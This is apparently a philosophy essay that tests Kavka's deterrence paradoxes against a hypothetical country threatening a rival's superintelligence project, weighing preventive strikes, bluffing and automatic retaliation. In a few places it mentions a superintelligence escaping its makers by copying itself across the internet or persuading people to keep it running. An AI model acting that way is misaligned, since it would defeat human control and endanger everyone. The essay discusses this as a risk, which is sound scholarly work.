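Lewis's complaint about discussions of American deterrence may apply to AI as well. A threat against cities could be terrible, and perhaps wrong, without creating Kavka's paradox, which arises only in a special deterrent situation. Kavka himself expected few real situations of that kind, because he thought bluffing would usually be a promising option, and a government that could get away with bluffing would not need a sincere intention to kill anyone. His paper was about preventing a nuclear attack, so applying it to an AI project requires checking each of his conditions again.

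The easiest condition to meet is that the threatened harm should not be much greater than the harm from the offence. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, even an attack on cities that led to a worldwide nuclear war could hardly be worse. If it would only make the rival the most powerful country in the world, destroying the rival's cities could easily do more harm. Kavka also required the defender to have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat if it failed. In the case of an AI project, whether the defender would have such reasons depends on when it would have to act.

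### One project at three moments

Suppose a country called Aldia correctly believes that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Its rival, Borvia, plans to train one over a year in a single large data centre. Aldia sincerely announces that it will destroy Borvia's three largest cities if Borvia goes ahead.

The case for the threat looks strongest before the project starts. Borvia has plans and a budget but no working data centre, and its government can still drop the project without losing much. If it does, everyone lives and Aldia never has to decide whether to attack.

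While the training is running, Aldia could destroy the data centre, which would be more useful than punishing Borvia because it would stop the training, at least until Borvia rebuilt. There could still be conclusive reasons against the strike. The data centre might stand in the middle of a city of five million people, or the strike might be almost certain to start a nuclear war. If Aldia had threatened such a strike, it would again be intending something wrong, and the paradox would return. But anyone who called the strike wrong would have to explain why preventing human extinction did not justify the deaths or the risk of war, which is a much harder argument than Kavka needed.

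Even bombing cities might work at this stage, since Borvia's government might shut down the project after losing one city to save the other two. But Aldia would then have deliberately killed a city full of innocent people to influence their government, when it could have stopped the training more reliably, and probably with fewer deaths, by attacking the data centre. This is a strong objection, but part of it no longer applies if Aldia can't attack the data centre.

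Once the dangerous system exists, retaliation may no longer be able to save anyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that people could stop a system only before it became superintelligent, because afterwards it could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it switched on. If they are right, destroying Borvia's cities would not stop the system, and destroying the data centre would probably be too late as well.

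The paradox arises in full if the system has escaped its makers. The country in Kavka's example could expect retaliation to punish the leaders who had attacked it and keep them from dominating the postwar world, and Kavka still thought the reasons against retaliating were conclusive. Aldia could hardly expect either benefit. By retaliating, it would kill millions of people who were likely to die soon anyway, and give up any remaining chance that the system would prove less dangerous than Aldia feared.

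The philosopher Daniel Farrell, in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990), explains why a justified threat does not automatically justify carrying it out. He imagines two people alone on an island. One threatens to kill the other if he attempts murder. The other tries, fails, and then changes so completely that he will never attack anyone again. Farrell thinks the threat was justified, but that anyone who does not believe in retribution should say that killing the man now is not. Killing him would require a forward-looking reason, such as preventing another attack. Aldia has such a reason to strike the data centre while the training is running, but loses it once the system has escaped.

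The one reason Aldia might still give for retaliating is to keep its threats believable, which matters only if there will be later AI projects to deter. Farrell accepts this kind of reason, since a victim who fails to carry out an ignored threat will find it harder to deter the next attacker. But if Borvia's superintelligence is about to kill everyone, there will be no later projects. If it isn't, Aldia was wrong about it, and would be destroying three cities to protect the credibility of a threat based on a mistake. Farrell also allows threats only against wrongdoers, not against innocent people they care about. On his account, Aldia should never have threatened the cities, though it might have been allowed to threaten the people running the project.

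### Pre-emption and prevention

A strike on the data centre has to come before the harm, so the argument about it is an argument about acting early. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan distinguishes pre-emption, the use of force against an imminent attack, from prevention, the use of force against a danger that is not yet imminent. The United Nations Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether this leaves room for pre-emption. According to McMahan, they agree that preventive war is illegal, but he thinks it might occasionally be morally justified.

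Striking Borvia during the training would be preventive because, even in the last hour before a dangerous system was completed, an armed attack by Borvia would not be imminent. Aldia could reply that it makes no difference to its people whether a system or an armed attack kills them, and one of McMahan's examples gives this some support. In it, you have an illness that will soon leave you temporarily paralysed. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you then, and you find his detailed plans in a diary, but he convinces the police that you are delusional, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill him now if there is no other way to survive. He concludes that an imminent attack matters largely as evidence that harm is coming, so someone who has equally good evidence earlier, and who could not defend themselves later, need not wait.

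Like the patient, Aldia cannot wait, but its evidence is much worse. The patient has a confession and a diary, while Aldia has an argument about how a kind of system that nobody has built yet would behave. McMahan thinks evidence about what states will do is already poor, and suggests checking how many of the predictions about states in last month's newspapers came true. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist.

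McMahan's most favourable real example is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building. He thinks there is a very strong case that the attack was legitimate, although it was illegal and governments condemned it. Iraq had so much oil that its claim to want the reactor for electricity was implausible, and an official newspaper had said the reactor was for use against "the Zionist enemy". Israel also had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards would have released radioactive material. It chose a Sunday, when it expected the French engineers working there to be away.

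A conventional night strike on Borvia's data centre could share several of these features, including the deadline. But data centres have many more peaceful uses than Osirak did, and Borvia's newspapers would probably be saying that this one would lead to a cure for cancer.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have proposed conditions for such a strike. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, would allow narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy had failed. The force would have to aim at preventing superintelligence and stop once the threat had gone. A strike on the data centre might meet that standard, but destroying the cities after Borvia had built the system could not, because it would no longer prevent anything.

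### Whether the builder commits an injustice

Kavka's conditions require the offence to be unjust as well as harmful. An asteroid that killed everyone would be harmful but not unjust. Borvia's project is clearly closer to an unjust offence than an asteroid strike is, but how much closer depends on what its leaders want and know.

Suppose a country's leaders want superintelligence so that they can disarm and rule every other country. McMahan thinks a person can become liable to defensive force just by forming an intention to kill. By "liable" he means that the person has lost the right not to be attacked when attacking them is a necessary and proportionate way to prevent the harm. On this view, leaders who planned to kill anyone who resisted them would be liable before they had a system to do it with.

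The case is less clear if they only want to be far ahead. Countries compete for advantages all the time, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They add that either country might still risk nuclear war to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the other's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate. Even if they are right about how frightened governments would act, fear of losing a competition does not make the competitor's project unjust.

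Suppose that Borvia's leaders wish nobody any harm, but have seen good evidence that the system could escape their control and continue because the project is profitable. They are at fault in roughly the way a drunk driver is. Whether other countries may use force against them could depend partly on what Borvia has agreed to. McMahan considers the possibility that Iraq really had forbidden weapons in 2003, in breach of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. He doubts that the breach alone could have justified a war, but it might have made Iraq liable to preventive action, because possessing the weapons would have been wrongful and would have increased the danger to others. A country that broke a treaty against building superintelligence would be in a similar position. If Borvia had never signed such a treaty, Aldia would have to show that the project was wrong in itself.

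The hardest case is a government that reasonably believes its system is safe, and such a government could well exist. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through a freak event and heads for a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks he may kill her. Although she is not to blame, she is liable because she chose to do something that she knew carried a small risk of killing someone, and he made no such choice.

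Good evidence that an act is justified can free someone from blame, but McMahan thinks they escape liability only if the act really is justified. Borvia's leaders could therefore be liable for a project they had every reason to think was safe. If the project really was safe and beneficial, they would not be liable, and Aldia would have attacked innocent people, however frightening its evidence had been. Aldia could not be sure whether the project was safe and beneficial until it was too late to act.

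Philosophers disagree about the driver, as McMahan admits, and some would excuse anyone who acts on good evidence. *Duty and Liability* (2012) argues instead that McMahan is too restrictive in limiting liability to people responsible for the danger. That view would make it easier to justify force against well-meaning builders, but it would not settle whether they had committed an unjust offence. One could call dying in someone else's experiment an injustice even if the experimenter is blameless, and that seems a fair description from the victim's side. But it stretches Kavka's language, since he was writing about wrongdoers.

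Even if the builders have done nothing to make themselves liable, a government could argue that it had to attack them because the danger was so great. McMahan imagines a five-year-old whose genes give him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer. If we may isolate him for life, we may do so for the same reason we may quarantine someone with a deadly disease. He has done nothing to deserve it, so we would be wronging him and would owe him compensation.

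Necessity could justify a preventive war in the same way, but McMahan sets a very strict standard because the deaths in such a war are almost certain and the danger it would prevent is speculative. He thinks the harm prevented would have to be "near-apocalyptic in magnitude". Human extinction is one of the few dangers that could qualify, if it is likely enough. That makes AI an unusually strong candidate for preventive force, but the argument no longer depends on the builders having done wrong.

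### Risk without consent

Some people think building superintelligence is unjust whatever the builders believe, because the rest of us haven't agreed to it. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a forum post written soon after Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, compares AI developers to someone who stakes your life as well as his own on a bet that could win him a fortune. He can't justify the bet by saying that you would benefit too if he won. The writer, who is nearsighted, would object to a stranger drugging them in an alley and performing laser eye surgery, even if the operation went well.

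The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 also treats consent as important. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in" (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

The most ambitious claim in the forum post is that even a safe AGI could be a hostile act, because it would impose its makers' values on everyone. The first reply objected that the post's argument would also make industrialisation an act of aggression, and favoured a liberal society in which people are free to build and sell technology if they obey the law. This is a good answer. In the post's thought experiment, before you may switch on your safe AGI, all eight billion people file past you, each with a gun and permission to shoot, and you are dead before the hundredth. That may be true, but a guess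 about what people would do doesn't show that they would be right, since many people would also have shot the inventor of the power loom.

The reply is less convincing about extinction. Imposing a risk on people without their consent is not always aggression, since everyone does this to strangers in small ways, for example by driving. But the size of the risk matters, and a one in ten thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The people at risk also cannot move away or claim compensation afterwards. No decent government would license a factory on those terms, so a project with even a small real chance of causing extinction seems unjust to people who never agreed to it.

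Even if a project to build superintelligence treats people in other countries unjustly, it does not follow that those countries may bomb it. A factory that poisons a river in a neighboring country also treats people unjustly, and we usually expect their government to complain, negotiate and sue before it uses force. This comparison weakens as the danger becomes greater and more certain. If everyone knew that a machine would kill them next week, it would be absurd to leave it alone because it was a civilian project. The disagreement about whether building superintelligence is aggression is therefore largely about how likely it is to kill people, and how well anyone can know this in advance.

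Even a clearly unjust project would make only some people in Borvia liable to attack. McMahan argues that soldiers can be liable while still in barracks and unaware of their leaders' plans, if they chose to join an army that might foreseeably fight an unjust war and would obey the order to fight. By this reasoning, AI engineers may be more liable than the soldiers, since they also chose their work and are already building the dangerous system. Most people in Borvia's cities have made no comparable choice. McMahan does not consider even high-school students who will probably become soldiers liable, because they have not yet made that choice. The injustice that Kavka's conditions require might therefore help justify force against the project, but it does not help justify killing the people Aldia has threatened.

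Aldia's position is more awkward if it has its own frontier AI projects. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A country with such a programme would be threatening others for doing what it was doing itself. McMahan describes a similar objection to the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, which relied on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent aggressive war and its hostile rhetoric. Critics pointed out that the United States also had such weapons, had fought such wars and was issuing threats, but the Bush administration would not have agreed that this gave Iraq a right to attack. Aldia could say that its own project was safer, but Borvia would presumably say the same. McMahan observes that most people believe any threat their own country poses must be just.

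Aldia's hypocrisy would not make Borvia's system less dangerous, so it would not by itself make stopping Borvia wrong. But it would suggest that Aldia did not fully believe its own warning. It would also mean that Aldia had not tried an obvious alternative, which is to offer to stop if Borvia does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States might reduce the chance of preventive war by holding back in ways that reassure its rivals, who might otherwise develop AI more recklessly to keep up. A government that has not tried anything like this can hardly claim that it has no choice but to threaten millions of people.

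### Whether the threat is necessary and would work

Kavka's defender probably has no other way to prevent the offence, but Aldia would usually have several, including the sabotage that MAIM depends on. Hendrycks and colleagues say in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that they are describing such threats, not advocating attacks. IAPS lists possible actions in order of severity, from cyberattacks up to nuclear weapons. Even the nuclear options are directed at machines. One is a strike on AI infrastructure, and the other is a set of explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across a continent and set AI development back by years. Aldia could set off the atmospheric explosions without knowing where the data centre was, but they could do terrible harm by cutting off power to hospitals and water supplies.

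A threat against cities would be necessary only if all of these were likely to fail, perhaps because Borvia had hidden its computers or spread the training over many protected sites. But if Aldia could not find the project, the threat would be less likely to deter Borvia, which could hope to finish unnoticed. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that threats of sabotage can keep AI development slow only while countries can see and sabotage each other's projects. A threat against cities would not require Aldia to be able to sabotage the project, but Aldia would still need to see it. The best fit for Kavka's conditions is therefore a project that everyone knows about but nobody can reach, such as a data centre deep under a mountain with its own power supply.

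Even then, Borvia would need to know what it must not do. IAPS notes that a country could gradually enlarge its training runs so that no single step seemed worth a war. It also offers a counterexample. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is still more cautious than it would otherwise be. Vagueness is tolerable when the penalty is a lost drone, but when it is the loss of three cities, a vague rule could lead Aldia to kill millions of people over a project that Borvia thought was allowed.

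A precise rule would have to rely on a stand-in for the danger, such as a number of chips. One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Whether the threat would deter also depends on what Borvia's leaders expect from superintelligence. If they want to dominate the world, they may expect it to protect them from retaliation. Rendall and colleagues mention fears that AI could find a rival's missile submarines or create an impenetrable missile defence. Aldia would be threatening to retaliate only after Borvia had built a system that might make retaliation impossible. If Borvia's leaders think their system is safe, they may not believe that anyone would destroy cities over it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related point in *Against racing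 to AGI* about MAIM, which they think can work only if the important decision-makers already believe in it.

Kavka required the intention to retaliate to be very likely to deter. IAPS estimates about a 25% chance that the dynamics of MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. This is the product of a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then interfere effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These estimates are one analyst's judgements and mostly concern sabotage, so we cannot infer from them how well a sincere threat against cities would work. But they give little reason to assume that Kavka's condition is met.

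A threat against AI development might also have to work for a long time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such deterrence to be temporary, because chips and algorithms will probably keep improving. If Aldia's threat had a 95% chance of holding each year, it would have only about a 36% chance of holding for twenty years. Even a few years' delay could be very valuable if researchers used it to make superintelligence safe, but a threat that will probably fail eventually would leave Aldia to decide whether to destroy the cities.

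## Whether a moral and rational government can sincerely make the threat

Aldia's leaders can foresee that decision when they make the threat. Suppose the prime minister is decent and clear-headed, and knows it would be wrong to destroy Borvia's cities once the superintelligence existed. Suppose also that Aldia is in a special deterrent situation, so that a sincere threat is probably the only way to stop the project. Kavka's first paradox implies that she should intend to retaliate, but he also argued that she is too good a person to form that intention.

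### Why a good leader cannot form the intention

Kavka reached this second paradox by asking what the prime minister would have to be like to intend the attack. She recognises that the moral reasons against it would be conclusive. If she doesn't accept that they settle what she should do, she isn't morally good. If she accepts this but is still disposed to attack, because her reasons for attacking motivate her more strongly, she is irrational. So nobody who is both good and rational can have the intention, or even form it, since forming an intention means ending up with it.

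She could swear to herself that she will do it, but Kavka thought this would only be an attempt to form the intention. Perhaps a few unusual people can make themselves disposed to do something just by vowing to do it, but he denied that this disposition would be a rational intention, because a rational intention has to come from the person's view of the reasons for acting. People can sometimes act for no reason without being irrational, but it is irrational to intend something for no reason when you know of strong reasons against it.

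A vengeful leader who wants to punish Borvia, regardless of the harm to other people, can sincerely threaten its cities. So a bad person can sometimes do the right thing when a good person can't. This contradicts what Kavka called the Right-Good Principle, that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. Most people would allow exceptions for good people who lack information or have some weakness. But the prime minister knows everything relevant, and her goodness, rather than a weakness, prevents her from making the threat sincerely.

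### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a similar difficulty in a case where nobody else gets hurt, which suggests that hers is not simply horror at the idea of killing millions of people. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A perfectly reliable brain scanner will check your intention. If you pass, you will have the money by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you are then free to change your mind.

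You would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will already have won or lost the money, so you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to. You know this at midnight, and if you plan to pass the scan and then pour the toxin away, you don't intend to drink it. The contract also forbids tricks such as seeing a hypnotist, hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or signing a binding agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you back out.

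Kavka concluded that people cannot intend whatever they want to, because their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. The million dollars is an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it.

You will certainly have to decide whether to drink from the vial, but the prime minister will probably never have to decide whether to destroy the cities, so she may find it easier not to think about what she would do. That might help a careless leader, but not one who has thought it through. She can also use the tricks that the billionaire forbids. Aldia could stake its money or its alliances on retaliating, much as you might have staked your savings on drinking. But no penalty could make it right to destroy three cities, even though a big enough one would give you a good reason to be ill for a day.

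The scanner is also more accurate than any that exists. Current lie detection is about 70% to 80% accurate (Wapner, 2024). If the billionaire's machine caught only 75% of liars, a person who lied about intending to drink would still win $250,000 on average. A government that expected similar odds might prefer to bluff, and would then not be in a special deterrent situation.

### Becoming worse in order to threaten

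If the prime minister can't form the intention, it seems unfair to blame her for not forming it. In his 1987 book, Kavka reworded the second paradox to say that forming the intention would be right for such agents "if they could". But she might be able to become someone who can form it. Kavka's third paradox is that it could be right for a good person to deliberately try to become corrupt for this purpose.

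She couldn't do this by an act of will, so Kavka thought she would have to start a process that might change her values. He compared her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. The prime minister might spend her evenings with people who hate Borvia, until she cared more about punishing its government than about the lives of its citizens. This would be an unusual kind of risk, because she might later kill on purpose. A mild-mannered boy who joins a violent gang takes the same kind of risk, whereas someone who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger risks killing by accident.

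One objection is that decent people are bad at corrupting themselves, so a decent leader would do better to bluff. Kavka replied that she could bluff while trying to corrupt herself, and keep bluffing if she failed. He also pointed out that some leaders are partly corrupt already. If a leader is vengeful enough to deter, the same argument implies that it could be wrong for him to reform. This version probably fits governments better, since a state with nuclear weapons and angry generals would only have to leave the generals in their posts.

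The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity for a good cause is incoherent, because a person whose sacrifice was justified would preserve their integrity by making it. Kavka answered that this would be true if doing wrong were the only way to lose one's virtue, but that one can also lose it by rightly starting a process that later makes one a worse person. That seems correct, since a social worker who joins a gang to reform it, expecting to pick up some of its values, may be right to join and still become a worse person. Kavka mentioned this case too, but noted that the social worker's corruption would be a side effect, whereas the prime minister's would be the means of preventing the disaster.

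He then compared three people in a special deterrent situation. The first refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen. We respect his love of virtue, but suspect that he cares too much about his own purity and too little about other people. The second corrupts himself and prevents the disaster. We admire him for giving up the virtue he loved, although his success makes us wonder how good he was to begin with. The third sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails. Kavka thought we are inclined to admire this man most, even though he is the only one who doesn't achieve what he set out to do. But unless he can bluff, his efforts don't help the people he was trying to save.

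Kavka's comparison treats virtue mostly as something the agent gives up for others. In a head of government, the loss would also be dangerous. A prime minister who had taught herself to disregard the lives of Borvia's citizens would presumably also disregard them in a border dispute or a trade war, while still controlling nuclear weapons. Kavka saw the general problem and, in a footnote, limited his first paradox to cases where the combined risk of *all* the evil acts that might follow from forming the intention is small. That condition would be hard to meet for a threat against AI development, which might have to stand for decades. Each new prime minister would have to be corrupt in the same way, and voters or party officials would have to keep choosing such people.

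Frederick Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, argues that a good leader can sincerely threaten retaliation without becoming a worse person. When she imagines the attack she is trying to deter, she feels angry, and in her imagination she chooses revenge although she knows it would be pointless and wrong. She and her enemies can treat this reaction as a fair guide to what she might really do. She then only has to keep the weapons and avoid requiring a long review before anyone can use them. In Kroon's view, she has a real conditional intention to retaliate, and there is nothing wrong with her character.

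It is doubtful whether this amounts to an intention. A man who warns his guests that he may lose his temper if they discuss his divorce is predicting his own behavior, and may sincerely hope to stay calm. Kroon's account also fits the AI case much less well. He accepts that anger is a weaker deterrent when the attack would fall on an ally, because leaders may turn out to be less furious than they imagined. Borvia might finish its training run before anyone in Aldia had been hurt. The prime minister would then have to be enraged by a disaster that had not yet happened, and that would kill Borvia's people as well as her own.

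### Gauthier and Lewis on a threat that has failed

Suppose the prime minister did somehow form the intention to retaliate. Borvia has gone ahead anyway, its system has escaped, and the missile crews are waiting for her order. Gauthier's 1984 paper, *Deterrence, Maximization and Rationality*, implies that giving the order would be rational.

Gauthier's argument starts from the usefulness of intending to retaliate. Suppose the project would do 100 units of harm and retaliation would add 10. If the threat reduces the chance of the project going ahead from 50% to 10%, it reduces the expected harm from 50 units to 11. It is therefore rational to form the intention, even though carrying it out would raise the harm from 100 units to 110. Gauthier thought that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so he concluded that retaliating must be rational too.

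In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Duncan MacIntosh notes that this sounds like arguing that something must be true because it would be useful. In a better version of the argument, Gauthier suggested that a rational person chooses a policy by its expected results and then sticks to it, provided nothing has changed except that the unlikely failure has happened. The prime minister knew the threat might fail and allowed for this when she made it. If she were the kind of person who reconsiders after a failure, Borvia would have had no reason to believe her.

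MacIntosh reports a strong objection by Mark Vorobej, who accepted for the sake of argument that we should judge acts by the policies behind them. Once the threat fails, the most useful policy changes from retaliating to not retaliating. So even someone who always follows the most useful policy should then abandon the policy of retaliating, and Borvia could have predicted this from the start. The game theorists Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour thought Gauthier's reasoning made sense only if the government had committed itself in advance in a way that made retaliation certain.

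Derek Parfit's objection also bears on what Borvia should do. In Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), two people live on a desert island, and one tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The victim's best defence is to become someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bully threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. On Gauthier's principle, it would be rational for the victim to keep the coconut and die, and Gauthier at one time accepted this. By the same reasoning, if it was useful for Borvia's leaders to become people who ignore threats, it would be rational for them to continue the project even when they knew that Aldia would destroy their cities. On this principle, both governments would be acting rationally even though millions of people would die for nothing.

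Lewis thought it was right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to carry it out, and that Gauthier was mistaken to try to settle one question by answering the other. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* he admitted only that it was sad that rightly forming the intention might cause wrongful retaliation. He would tell the prime minister that she was right to form the intention and should now ignore it.

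Lewis also suggested, in Gauthier's favour, that people may be unable to acquire an intention without acquiring some desire that would move them to carry it out. Carrying it out would then serve one of their desires. He replied that doing so would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire conflicts with everything else the person wants. If the prime minister had made herself want revenge, destroying the cities would satisfy that desire but go against nearly everything she cared about before.

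Dworkin, who condemned threats against civilians, agreed with Gauthier that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. But Claire Finkelstein, in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (1999), writes that a military commander may threaten an enemy with disproportionate retaliation, although carrying it out would not normally be permissible. Most people would probably agree with her, though they might be imagining that the commander is bluffing.

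Gauthier later changed his mind. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) describes two farmers who would each do better by harvesting together. The one whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. Gauthier argues that he can still sincerely promise to return it, because even after keeping the promise he will be better off than if he had harvested alone. A failed threat doesn't pass this test, because carrying it out leaves the person who made it worse off than if they had never threatened. Gauthier therefore concluded that it would be irrational to carry out an apocalyptic threat, and that a rational person cannot sincerely intend to, however useful the intention would be. This brought him close to Kavka's second paradox. On this view, the prime minister should not give the order, and if she had been fully rational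 she could not have made the threat sincerely.

Lewis's advice about what to do after the threat fails seems right. Nothing that was true when the prime minister made the threat gives her a reason to kill people once it has failed. But his view doesn't help her form the intention to retaliate. If she agreed with him beforehand, she would expect to hold back, and Kavka thought that expectation would prevent her from being sincere.

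Lewis doubted that any real commander would face so clear a choice. After a large nuclear attack, an American president would not know how much of the country could survive or how many missiles the enemy had left. A counterattack might be useless, but it might also disarm the enemy or stop the war, so it could be the best available gamble. Lewis hoped that American officers intended to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right. He thought this intention was frightening enough to deter anyone, and that officers who intended anything worse were a needless danger to mankind and the country should remove them from their posts.

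Aldia's prime minister would be uncertain too, but her uncertainty would rarely be a reason to attack cities. The chance that the system is still inside the data centre is a reason to bomb the data centre, and the chance that it is harmless is a reason not to bomb anything. A government that followed Lewis would therefore threaten to attack the project, not the cities. That might be enough to deter Borvia if its data centre were exposed. If the data centre were deep under a mountain, Aldia would have no useful attack to threaten and would face Kavka's paradox again.

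### MacIntosh's proposal to change one's aims

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, thinks that both of Gauthier's theories fail. He argues that the 1994 theory has the same problem that Vorobej found in the 1984 theory, which MacIntosh calls the reversion problem. For example, once a neighbour has helped with your harvest, the most advantageous intention is to break your promise.

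He also argues that the 1994 theory contradicts itself. Suppose someone offered to brainwash the prime minister into sincerely intending to retaliate. Under the theory, she should accept, because refusing would probably lead to disaster, but she should also refuse, because accepting would give her an intention that the theory forbids. MacIntosh thinks the same problem affects any theory that requires people always to promote some aim and never to intend anything against it.

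MacIntosh's solution is that a rational person's aims should change when changing them would best serve the old ones. The prime minister begins by wanting as little harm as possible. A sincere threat is the best way to achieve this, so she comes to want as little harm as possible *except* for harm she must inflict in carrying out a deterrent threat. She can now sincerely intend to retaliate, because retaliating would serve her new aim. MacIntosh thinks that in a fully rational person this change would happen without brainwashing, much as beliefs change in response to evidence.

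If Borvia ignored the threat, this prime minister would order the attack unless she learned that the threat could never have made the project less likely, for example because Borvia's leaders would have gone ahead regardless. If the threat had reduced the chance of the project going ahead from 50% to 10% and she had been unlucky, she would destroy the cities. MacIntosh accepts that this would cause enormous and pointless harm, but he says the harm is no longer a reason for her to hold back, because she has justifiably stopped caring about it.

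This may show that she is consistent, but it doesn't show that the people in the cities have any less claim not to be killed. MacIntosh separates what is good from what a rational person must care about. He describes her change as a move towards immorality in desperate circumstances, though he thinks it unfair to call her a monster. Morally, his proposal is very close to Kavka's third paradox, except that the prime minister's own rationality corrupts her.

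His charge of contradiction also assumes that the duty to promote an aim has no exceptions. Someone who believes that it is always wrong to form a wrongful intention can say that the prime minister should refuse the brainwashing, even if disaster follows. The dissertation *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* takes roughly this position and concludes that being good never prevents anyone from acting rightly.

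### Leaving retaliation to a machine or to other people

If a good leader can't intend to retaliate, she could arrange for something or someone else to do it. Kavka mentioned that strategists had considered two kinds of "retaliation-agent": machines that respond automatically and people known to be eager for revenge. He suggested that her own corrupted future self would be a third.

A machine that retaliates automatically seems to remove the second paradox. The prime minister would only have to switch it on, which she has good reason to do now because it may stop the project. If Borvia went ahead, she would have nothing left to decide. MacIntosh imagines an irremovable metal frame that would force your finger onto the launch button. Since you would not be choosing to press it, he argues, only the earlier choice to put the frame on needs to be rational. He adds that the device should not fire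 if it turns out it could never have deterred anyone.

Warren Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, argued that the right to punish rests on the right to protect oneself by threatening punishment. He imagined machines that could detect a crime, identify the criminal and impose a penalty, and that nobody could call off once they were running. He argued that people may switch on such machines to protect themselves from crime, and that the criminals whom the machines punish cannot complain that their rights were violated. If so, he thought, people may also threaten ordinary punishment and carry it out, because punishing a criminal themselves wrongs him no more than the machine would have.

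Farrell's island example is a reason to doubt Quinn's last step. But even if Quinn is entirely right, his argument is about wrongdoers, who can avoid the penalty by obeying the law. Most people in Borvia's cities cannot control whether their government trains a superintelligence. Michael Otsuka (1996) observes in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means* that Quinn thought it wrong to punish even a guilty aggressor solely to deter others, because this would use him as a means. It is even harder to see how a government could justify using innocent people in that way.

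The machine lets the prime minister avoid intending to give an order later. But when she switches it on, she intends it to kill millions of people if Borvia goes ahead, because otherwise it would be useless to her. It makes little moral difference that she would not be pressing the button at the time. Someone who posts a letter bomb is no less responsible if he is asleep when it goes off. If the machine fired, the prime minister would have killed those people by switching it on months or years earlier. Even if it never fired, she would have exposed them to the danger. By building the machine, she acts wrongly sooner and loses the chance to change her mind.

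That lost chance matters to the people in the cities. Suppose a human leader's threat leaves a 10% chance that Borvia will go ahead, and that the leader would then retaliate half the time. The chance of a massacre is 5%. A machine would retaliate every time, so it would make them safer from attack only if it reduced the chance of Borvia going ahead to less than 5%. It might, because Borvia would know that nobody could relent.

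The machine would also have to use an indirect measure of the danger, such as the number of chips running in one place, so it could destroy three cities because of a large weather model. A leader might notice the mistake in time, but if she could stop the machine, Borvia would have less reason to fear it.

Vengeful officials might notice such a mistake too, and might refuse to attack. But they might also welcome an excuse to attack, or attack for reasons unrelated to AI. The prime minister would not avoid blame by appointing them, just as someone who hires a killer does not avoid it by staying at home. She would be giving them the power to destroy cities because she expected them to do what she knew to be wrong. If she kept a veto that Borvia knew about, Borvia might count on her to use it, and if she kept the veto secret but meant to use it, she would be bluffing.

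## Bluffing, ambiguity and accepting a risk of war

The prime minister could avoid intending a massacre by bluffing. She would announce that Aldia will destroy Borvia's three largest cities if the project goes ahead, but privately resolve never to give the order. The Wrongful Intentions Principle does not forbid this, because it concerns only her intentions. McMahan points out that ruling out bluffs would require the broader principle that it is wrong even to *threaten* what it would be wrong to do. He thinks it would be absurd to object to a deterrent that is purely a bluff just because it involves deceit.

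### What a bluff requires

A threat deters if the rival fears it might be sincere, which is why Kavka thought bluffing would generally be promising. If Borvia's leaders thought there was a one in ten chance that Aldia meant its threat, going ahead would mean accepting a one in ten chance of losing three cities, and few projects are worth that risk. Lewis makes a similar point about the American arsenal in *Devil's bargains and the real world*. A country can threaten worse retaliation than it intends, because the enemy can't know what it intends, or whether it would do something worse when angry.

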